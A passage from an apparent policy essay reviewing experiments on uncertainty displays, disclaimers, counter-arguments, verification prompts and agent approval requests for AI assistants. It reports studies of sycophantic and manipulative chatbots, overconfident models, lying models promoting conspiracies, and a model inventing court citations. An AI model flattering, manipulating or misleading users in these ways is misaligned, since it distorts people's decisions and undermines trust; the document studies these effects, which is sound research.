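Providers can correct some of this. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. OpenAI could show users 82% instead. But the model gave nearly all its answers more than 90% confidence, so the corrected display would show roughly 82% almost every time and would not help users choose which answers to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more and was close to calibrated in the audit's easier condition. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors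 for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that made open-weight models' confidence better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones across 16 benchmarks. Poor confidence figures therefore partly result from what developers choose to train for.

Most of these tests use questions with one right answer. It is much less clear what "80% confident" would mean for a travel plan, a condolence letter or a task that an agent carries out in 30 steps.

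### What people do with the display

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's unclear, but it seems"). The first-person hedge raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, compared with 74.2% for people with no AI.

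The researchers chose at random which questions got a hedge, so the hedge was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Hedging seems to have worked by making people more careful. In the first-person group, 34.1% reported using their own web search for hedged answers, compared with 23.0% for unhedged ones.

General caution helps when the AI is wrong half the time, but an ordinary assistant is right far more often. In the group with the impersonal hedge, adding it to a right answer cut participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, and adding it to a wrong answer raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. At those rates, hedging 1,000 answers of which 900 were right would produce about 105 fewer correct decisions on the right answers and only about 15 more on the wrong ones. A good assistant therefore has to hedge mostly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

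Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell, without help, which answers those are. Their 301 participants read answers from older models, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each was right. The models' internal confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only about 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling the difference.

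Participants' estimates improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example "I am not sure" when it was low. The researchers simulated this by selecting suitable cases from data they had already collected rather than running a new trial. The better estimates didn't lead to more correct answers on the multiple-choice questions. Participants could see that an answer was doubtful but rarely had a better one. When they chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. An uncertainty display therefore needs to come with a practical way to check the answer.

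Small changes in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". If a law required assistants to express confidence in words, a firm could raise reliance by 32 percentage points by replacing "sure" with "confident".

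The evidence on colour is contradictory. In an early experiment on shopping decisions, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), colour-coding doubtful information helped users spot errors and make more accurate choices. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* had 400 people answer logic questions, see advice from GPT-4o and answer again. Marking uncertain words in red made people reject more bad advice, but they also seemed to reject more good advice.

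*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found the reverse. Its 192 participants answered medical questions with an AI that was right half the time. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, another saw a figure for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw less certain words shaded in deeper red. None of the displays improved accuracy, and the shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. With figures for each step, the share of answers that people checked by clicking a link fell from 55.7% to 31.8%.

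The table summarizes the three experiments. Its percentages are comparable only within each experiment, partly because *To Rely or Not to Rely?* counted only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Experiment | Display | Right answers followed | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | None | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| | First-person hedge on half the answers | 90.2% | 47.8% |
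| | Impersonal hedge on half the answers | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, logic questions | None | 66% | 44% |
| | Fixed disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| | Uncertain words marked in red | 52% | 62% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | None | 82.7% | 48.3% |
| | One figure for the whole answer | 76.6% | 44.9% |
| | A figure for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 48.1% |
| | Words shaded by uncertainty | 88.6% | 42.7% |

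The two designs with red words may have had different results because they treated the rest of the text differently. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* marked only words below a set probability, so the red stood out as a warning. Villavicencio and colleagues shaded the whole text by degree, so a mostly pale answer may have looked mostly verified. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

More surprisingly, the fixed disclaimer was the only display in that experiment that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. It told people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. The improvement appeared only on the logic questions, not when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants also saw the disclaimer on just four answers, too few for them to learn to ignore it.

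Larger and newer studies of fixed notices are less encouraging. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) put a banner above a chat with a flattering AI in an experiment with 2,610 people. A label saying only that it was an AI had no significant effect on what people thought of it. Explicit warnings about flattery slightly lowered their trust but hardly changed how far its advice swayed them. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information. People who saw a banner at the top of an AI answer rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.11, compared with 3.12 among people who saw no disclaimer. These self-ratings are a weak test, but they give no sign that the banner worked.

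### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots now rarely say that they are not doctors. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the share also fell steeply within companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of replies in 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in 2.1% in 2025.

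The study reports a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 average is hard to reconcile with its results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 26.0% to 68.8% of images, depending on the type of image.

Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the AI's own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and not suggestions to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) counted both. Reis and colleagues sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 replies advised seeing a medical professional. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on Sharma and colleagues' questions, but 89% of its replies to Reis and colleagues' queries contained an explicit or urgent referral. The queries differed, since Reis and colleagues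 selected people describing undiagnosed symptoms. Still, the studies together suggest that chatbots have largely stopped stating their own limits but still advise people to see a doctor.

A referral is more useful than a disclaimer because it tells the patient what to do. The models also made their referrals more urgent for more serious symptoms. But the human raters judged that online advice was enough to begin with for 34% of the queries, so when nearly every reply includes a referral, patients can't tell from it whether they need an appointment. A referral also doesn't show whether the rest of the reply is right. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports a study that rated half of the answers that five chatbots gave to evidence-based questions as "somewhat" or "highly" problematic.

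Sharma and colleagues could not determine why the disclaimers disappeared, because companies do not publish how their safety features work. Whatever the reason, a regulator that wants a warning to last cannot count on firms to keep it voluntarily.

### What a rule could ask for

A generic notice is easy to require and inspect. Any provider can add one, which was the appeal of New York's vetoed A3411. But at best it makes people a little more careful about everything, and the larger studies suggest that it often doesn't do even that.

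A confidence figure for each answer could show people where to be careful, but only if the model can supply a reliable one. A law requiring every assistant to show a percentage would put precise-looking numbers on answers from models that score worse than a guesser. Kim and colleagues advise regulators against blanket requirements on expressing uncertainty until there is more research. They disclose that they worked for an American technology company, which has an obvious interest in that advice, but the later experiments support it. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells firms to test them with their own users.

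A more promising rule would require a visible warning only on the answers most likely to be wrong. In the invented example above, those are the 200 answers stated at 55%, of which 80 are wrong. At the rates Kim and colleagues measured, users would lose about 14 correct decisions and gain 12 with an impersonal hedge, and lose about 4 and gain 7 with a first-person hedge. These are small effects from one experiment with an old model, but they show how much the result depends on the wording and on how well the model can pick out its errors.

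Such a rule should cover only factual questions in fields where someone can establish the right answer, since nobody can measure calibration without one. Besides calibration, it should require discrimination (higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones) and a link or other way to check the answer beside the warning. Exempting models that cannot meet the standard would reward developers for neglecting it, so a regulator could instead set a date by which any assistant that answers such questions must comply.

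## Choosing a feature: adding counter-arguments

A counter-argument gives users a specific reason why an answer may be wrong, which an uncertainty display doesn't. This might work better than a general warning. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) proposes that many errors of judgement arise because people don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality, the researchers prompted participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or with material that made the opposite more noticeable. Both methods corrected bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

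An assistant can add counter-arguments by listing reasons against its own answer. This takes the least computing, but a model that has missed an error may miss it again when it looks for objections. The assistant can also argue for a rival answer at similar length, or ask the user a question that lets them find the objection themselves. A provider can instead use a second model to raise objections, which takes more computing and helps most if the two models make different mistakes.

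### Experiments in which decisions improved

Seeing both sides of a factual dispute has helped people judge it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged whether claims about the disease were true. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% when a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

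The sessions with one adviser also suggest that an assistant that simply contradicted its users would not make them more accurate overall. In 223 sessions, the adviser argued against the participant's first answer. Participants corrected 62 of their 83 wrong answers but abandoned 71 of their 140 right ones, so they ended up with nine fewer right answers.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser brought no improvement. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, which helps explain the large gain. The final accuracy was still not far above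 the 50% expected from guessing. These debates also had no default answer, whereas an assistant would normally give its own answer before the objection.

AI has also helped groups make better decisions, though its role as devil's advocate may have contributed little. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision. Each member had information that the others lacked, so they had to pool it to identify the best of three candidates. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5, which did not have the correct answer, followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member to speak or make the case for another candidate. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without AI.

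The researchers did not test the three interventions separately. When GPT-5 addressed the whole group, members shared more of their private information about the best candidate, but summaries and nudges could have that effect without any objection from the AI. Groups with AI were also more likely to agree unanimously, and only unanimous choices could count as correct. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI devil's advocate made one junior group member feel less alone in disagreeing. Another thought the extra effort was pointless if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

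There is less evidence on assistants that ask questions instead of giving answers. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people short writing tasks with six kinds of friction, including a chatbot that replied only with questions challenging the user's premises. All six made the tasks slower and more demanding but also made people feel the work was more their own. The study didn't test whether people made better decisions.

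A gentler design compares the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably have given. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the design improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing accuracy.

### Sycophancy, and assistants built to disagree

Counter-arguments could also offset sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to please users by agreeing with or flattering them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic version felt about 25% more "in the right" than those who used a non-sycophantic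 one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. An exploratory analysis in the paper's 2025 preprint suggests that non-sycophantic advice more often led users to consider the other person's perspective.

Users rarely notice sycophancy. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them. Participants flagged only 4.0% of its sycophantic messages. When a second model warned of manipulation as it happened, they followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% without warnings.

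These experiments compare one chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people would do better without AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included that comparison, and its results are more reassuring. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, ranging from investments to public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot, and accuracy on questions with a right answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

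Participants' choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments, but the number of questions it asked made no apparent difference. The gain in accuracy is an improvement, though convergence isn't necessarily one when the decision is a matter of taste. Ordinary assistants evidently give people some useful opposing information already, so a mandate would add less than research on sycophancy alone suggests.

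Assistants built to disagree have mostly made people less certain without measurably improving their decisions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Chatbots that challenged people's views made them less extreme and less certain, but people preferred the sycophantic ones. The reduction in extremity was small, at 2.28 percentage points (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). Sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. New York's ban on flattery toward minors could therefore remove the praise but leave the one-sided facts.

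Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement. When simulated users pressed it to accept wrong answers, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. In policy discussions with 200 people, the accuracy-first version was more likely to reduce their confidence but did not change their opinions significantly more often. When another 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails, the accuracy-first version did not significantly improve the final drafts. Users also found it less respectful and less satisfying.

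Even when people change their minds, they may not be making better decisions. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an AI contradicted people's diagnoses of their own symptoms. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 148 trials and kept their own, with less confidence, in 176. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 130 people judged two moral dilemmas with no agreed right answer. After reading a counter-argument from ChatGPT, 32% reversed their judgement in the first dilemma and 37% in the second. In the second dilemma, older people with lower cognitive scores were more likely to reverse their judgement. Some users might therefore experience a counter-argument as pressure to change their minds.

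Lower confidence can still be useful if it leads someone to check a fact or wait a day before making an irreversible choice, but many users would not choose it. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one rather than the neutral or challenging one.

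### Whether to take a job abroad

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is inclined to accept a two-year job in Singapore for 30% more pay, and asks whether she should. A sycophantic reply would dwell on the money and the adventure. An assistant required to present both sides would add that rent could absorb the raise, that her partner might not be allowed to work there, and that her current employer might not take her back. It could also ask what would make her regret the move a year from now, which might reveal something it doesn't know, such as a parent's illness.

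Only she can decide how much each of these things matters, so the assistant should present both sides properly. If she had been inclined to stay, the same duty would have required it to make the case for going. After hearing the case for staying, she might still take the job but settle her partner's visa first. That would be a better decision, but an experiment that counted only changes of mind would not record the improvement.

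Parts of her question do have a right answer. Immigration rules determine whether her partner can work in Singapore, so the assistant should look them up instead of arguing both sides.

### Whether vaccines cause autism

Suppose a parent asks the assistant whether vaccines cause autism. Large studies have found no link, so the answer is no. A rule that always required both sides would make the assistant follow that answer with a case for the link, just as it followed the case for Singapore with a case against. The parent could reasonably conclude that experts disagree.

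Journalists have made this mistake, known as false balance. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read different news articles. Those who read claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism were less certain that there was no link and more likely to think experts were divided. The Open University's *MMR and the media* describes the same problem in British coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Between April and October 2002, the share of survey respondents who thought there was equal evidence on both sides rose from 39% to 53%. The survey alone can't show that the coverage caused the rise, but the experiment makes that explanation more plausible.

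A chatbot could do more damage than an article because it can respond to a person's particular doubts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that models allowed to lie could substantially increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026).

A blanket duty to add counter-arguments might create false balance, a problem that assistants don't currently have. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on climate change, vaccines and evolution. None drifted into false balance when a user expressed doubt, though one rebutted vaccine myths less firmly.

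The assistant can still help the parent consider the opposite. It can explain that signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children receive routine vaccines, and that a 1998 paper suggesting a link was later retracted. It can also explain how researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no difference in autism rates. This addresses the reasons for the parent's doubt without implying that the evidence is evenly split. By contrast, the assistant could fairly present both sides of whether schools should require vaccination, because that question is partly about values.

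### What a rule would have to specify

A workable rule would require counter-arguments when a decision depends on the user's own priorities and either the user states a preference or the assistant recommends an option. It would exclude factual questions on which the evidence is strong. Software can make some of these distinctions. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, GPT-5 rated how much each intervention would help the conversation, from 0 to 100, and intervened only when the score was above 70. The devil's advocate intervention scored higher when people agreed quickly without raising objections.

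Any such system will misclassify some questions. If it fails to add a counter-argument on the Singapore question, the user gets the same answer as she would today. But adding one on the vaccine question would cast doubt on a true answer. A regulator should therefore prefer a system that adds no counter-argument when the classification is uncertain.

The rule also has to say how strong the opposing case must be. Carro and colleagues gave both sides the same model and the same 100-word limit per turn. An inspector could easily check for equal length, but equal length would imply equal support even where one side has much better evidence. A better rule would require the assistant to give the most important true considerations against the favoured option and indicate how well the evidence supports each. This would rule out invented objections and give an inspector grounds to reject deliberately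 weak ones.

Someone then has to judge whether an assistant complies. Conlon and Schwardmann used a method that a regulator could borrow. They wrote two opening messages for each of their 30 decisions, one leaning each way, and sent all 60 to 102 other models. A regulator could use such pairs to measure how one-sided an assistant is:

one-sidedness = P(argument appears | it supports the user's leaning) − P(argument appears | it opposes the user's leaning)

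An assistant that gives both users the same arguments scores zero. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment scored 0.29, and one instructed to be more sycophantic scored 0.59. The researchers had a language model do the rating and checked its ratings against those of human assistants. Providers could run this test themselves, and the regulator could repeat it on questions the providers hadn't seen.

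Independent reviewers would also need to check a sample of answers for accuracy and important omissions, because an assistant could get a low score by giving both users the same false arguments, or none at all.

### Whether the state would be steering opinion

A government that decides when an assistant must object gains some influence over what people think. Officials could classify a politically awkward question as settled, or demand "balance" on a scientific finding they dislike. Deferring to a government health agency would not remove this risk, since a new administration could change the agency's position without new evidence.

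A duty to add counter-arguments can still be neutral between views. The paired test treats the person who wants to move abroad the same as the person who wants to stay, and it doesn't require the assistant to favour either choice. This is a good answer for personal decisions, but a weaker one for political and scientific disputes, because someone must first decide which questions are open, and that decision is often part of the dispute. Limiting the duty to personal decisions would avoid most of this problem, although a court might still treat a neutral duty as compelled speech.

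Even a neutral rule might make users feel steered. In a study by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw the chatbots that challenged them as highly biased and the sycophantic ones as unbiased. An assistant may seem less biased if it sets out the case for each option instead of only arguing against the one the user prefers.

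## Choosing a feature: verification prompts and forced pauses

Verification prompts and forced pauses leave the checking to the user, so they could work even with a model that is bad at estimating how likely it is to be wrong and at finding the best objection to its own answer. In experiments, they have helped people catch some wrong answers, but they seem to depend on people having a practical way to check. Designs that require more of the user have not reliably done better than milder ones.

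### From a link to a first attempt

The least demanding design is a link from a claim to its source, which takes no time unless the user opens it. But an unopened link can still reassure people. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. A provider can guard against made-up sources, without relying on the user, by having software confirm that each link leads to a real document.

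A "check this" prompt asks the user to verify an answer before relying on it. Its benefit may extend beyond that answer. In earlier research, people kept making an AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), people classified tissue samples with an AI that was wrong about some of them, then classified more samples without it. A warning about AI error reduced the number of the AI's mistakes they repeated.

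The other designs withhold the AI's answer, either for a set time (a delay) or until the user asks for it (click to reveal). The most demanding design makes users commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, then lets them change their minds. It is meant to counter anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming a view.

### An experiment with photographs of meals

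Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three ways of holding the answer back. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested and explained replacements, but in a quarter of cases it missed the main source of carbohydrates. Each participant used two versions of the program. Some versions showed the suggestion at once, one had no AI, and the others made people click for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or choose for themselves first.

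The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Click, wait or choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With friction, people corrected more than three times as many of the AI's errors, though they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Across all questions, friction made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with friction and 72% without it, so friction apparently led them to reject some good advice. At the same rates, if an assistant were right 900 times in 1,000, friction would lead people to correct 19 more of its errors but choose wrongly about 45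 more times when it was right.

The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly. On average, fewer than 50 people used each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, it gives a regulator no reason to require a 30-second wait instead of a click.

The experiment's evidence for an effect on errors is stronger than its evidence that people dislike the friction that helps them most, though later papers often cite it for the second claim. People found the versions with friction more complex, but they were only slightly less willing to use the system often (an average of 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and the difference was not significant. The evidence for dislike is a correlation in which people who liked their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions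 Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as health care to tolerate friction more, but says that consumers typically abandon products that demand mental effort.

### The cost of checking

People can reasonably leave some answers unchecked, since checking takes effort and the answer is often right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats reliance as a choice in which people weigh that effort against the benefits of checking. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

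A completed sudoku is easy to check in this sense, because anyone can see whether a row contains two sevens. A paragraph explaining why one job applicant is better than another is harder to check, because the reader has to go through both applications.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested a design that explains only part of the answer. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that showing the complete solution worked better still. That makes sense for the network, where someone who can see the whole path only has to add up its length. Hiding part of the path makes people think harder but also gives them less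 to check.

A delay has a similar weakness. It slows people down before they accept an answer but doesn't make mistakes easier to find, and someone with no means of checking will just wait. A regulator choosing between a compulsory pause and a link that opens the source at the relevant sentence should probably prefer the link, although these experiments did not compare the two.

### Plans, drafts and workarounds

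The essays and reports that people now ask chatbots to write are very different from photographs of meals. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. The "Assumptions" group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. The "WhatIf" group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked a button marked "Proceed".

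According to the paper's abstract, Assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but it did so only in comparison with WhatIf. Neither exercise, nor the two together, differed significantly from the "Proceed" button in how often people accepted faulty work.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the simple averages in two ways. The odds of an accurate judgement with Assumptions were less than half those with the button, although Assumptions ranked first in the averages. People also did better on the tasks with errors, not worse. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had counted mistakes instead of accurate judgements, in which case Assumptions would have beaten the button, but that is only a guess. As the results stand, a regulator can't cite them as proof that a thinking exercise works better than none.

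The exercises did change what people looked at. In separate interviews with 12 people, some who had skipped the plan went back to it, and many reopened the source material.

Chen and Gero tested six kinds of friction on short writing tasks, and with every kind, people took longer on average than they did without AI. People took an average of 3.15 minutes to write a paragraph with an ordinary chatbot and about twice as long with the slowest design, which required prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies about half as long as the prompt.

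Friction did help most people remember what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 with a chatbot that only asked questions, and 0.88 without AI. Only the design that made people draft their own response first did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest this was because the chatbot still gave people finished prose to adopt after they had contributed an idea. Similarly, in the classroom trial, making students attempt a task before opening the AI did not significantly improve their learning.

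Participants also found ways around the friction. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. When the chatbot's text disappeared after 15 seconds, one participant gave up on the chatbot and wrote the paragraph alone. That would count as success only if the aim was to reduce the use of AI rather than improve it.

### Where forcing people to think did not help

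Poonsiriwong and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the most demanding version of their warnings about manipulative chatbots would work best. One version let people dismiss each warning, while another required them to type a reply before continuing.

Dismissible warnings cut the share of manipulative recommendations people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. One recommendation was for a hotel that cost more than its rival and had worse reviews. Half of the people without warnings chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissible ones. People who had to reply followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from either group.

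The experiment gives no sign that the compulsory reply helped, though with only 30 people in each group, it doesn't prove that the reply made the warnings worse. The number of interruptions may partly explain the lack of benefit. The detector's error rates imply that people had to write about 13 replies during 28 chatbot messages, including about four to messages that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. The program accepted any text, so people could reply without thinking.

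In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla and colleagues, 2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with advice from a biased AI. None of three forcing designs reduced the effect of that bias on their decisions, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' account of the study.

A plausible explanation is that some errors are harder to check than others. Someone who looks longer at a meal can spot the rice that the AI missed. But bias against a group is a pattern across many cases, and someone looking at a single patient may have nothing to compare the advice with, however long they think.

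Changing the advice itself may work better for such decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When a similarly biased AI gave only a descriptive flag, their decisions stayed unbiased. The flag left people to draw their own conclusion without adding a step or delay.

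Medical researchers had mixed results with forcing techniques long before chatbots. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which prompts at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias did. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), on ophthalmologists' views of measures against anchoring, cites a 2014 controlled trial on diagnosis by Sherbino and colleagues, which has "ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies" in its title. *Who Does What?* cites some research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

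### Who benefits

Some people enjoy effortful thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition and measure with a short questionnaire. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes the trait as stable over time and cites research in which people who scored higher on it made better decisions and gained more from cognitive forcing. If that is right, a single compulsory setting could widen the gap between careful and careless users.

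The original evidence supports this only in part. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues split participants by their need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, friction raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient removed and the best replacement chosen) from 2% to 11% in the high group, but only from 3% to 6% in the low group, which was not significant. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved substantially, the high group from 8% to 29% and the low group from 9% to 26%.

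The people who gained most clearly from friction, those high in need for cognition, needed it no less than others. They did better across all the questions, but without friction they were just as bad as everyone else at correcting the AI's errors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people low in need for cognition are more likely to overrely on AI, but its figures for complete answers suggest the opposite. Without friction, people low in the trait adopted the AI's whole wrong suggestion 22% of the time, compared with 39% for people high in it, and made more mistakes of their own instead.

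The psychiatric study is more worrying for a uniform rule, because there the failure was most marked among people low in need for cognition.

A provider could fit the friction to each person, but it would have to infer a personality trait from their behaviour, and many users would reasonably object. Letting users choose is simpler. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to switch between challenging questions and direct help. One found the questions frustrating after settling on an argument and wanting only facts to support it. ChatGPT's Study Mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025, lets students ask for step-by-step guidance instead of an answer, though the students who most need it may not turn it on.

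Friction is probably easier to vary by task than by person. A tutoring product can ask for a first attempt because practice is the point, but it would be absurd for an assistant to ask the same of someone who wants a train time. Collins and colleagues tested this kind of selective friction on language models in 2024, in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*.

### Approving what an agent does

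An agent that acts for the user needs a different kind of check, because the user may have no answer to read until the agent has already sent the email or deleted the file. Providers therefore make many agents stop and ask for approval before acting. This forced pause should come at the right moment, but it works only if the user reads the request.

Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Developers who supervise coding agents have called the work "stultifying". In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These accounts suggest that people may approve requests out of habit, but they don't show how many harmful actions people let through. A high approval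 rate wouldn't show that either, since most of what a good agent proposes deserves approval. Researchers would have to see how people respond to requests they should refuse.

Suppose an agent booking a holiday asks permission 20 times, first to open websites and fill in forms, and finally to pay £1,800 for a non-refundable ticket. By the twentieth request, the user is used to saying yes. If the agent asked only about the payment, the request would stand out. But the user would then not see smaller mistakes, such as a wrong date on a form, until the end, so the payment request would have to show the dates as well as the price.

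Approving a plan at the start also reduces the number of requests, but people may not read the plan. Of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, four read the plan before the draft, five concentrated on the draft, and three consulted the plan only when they needed it. A plan also can't show people what the agent decides later.

Research on security software offers some evidence that well-placed interruptions can work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. They also cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded a warning much less when it appeared at a natural break than when it interrupted a task.

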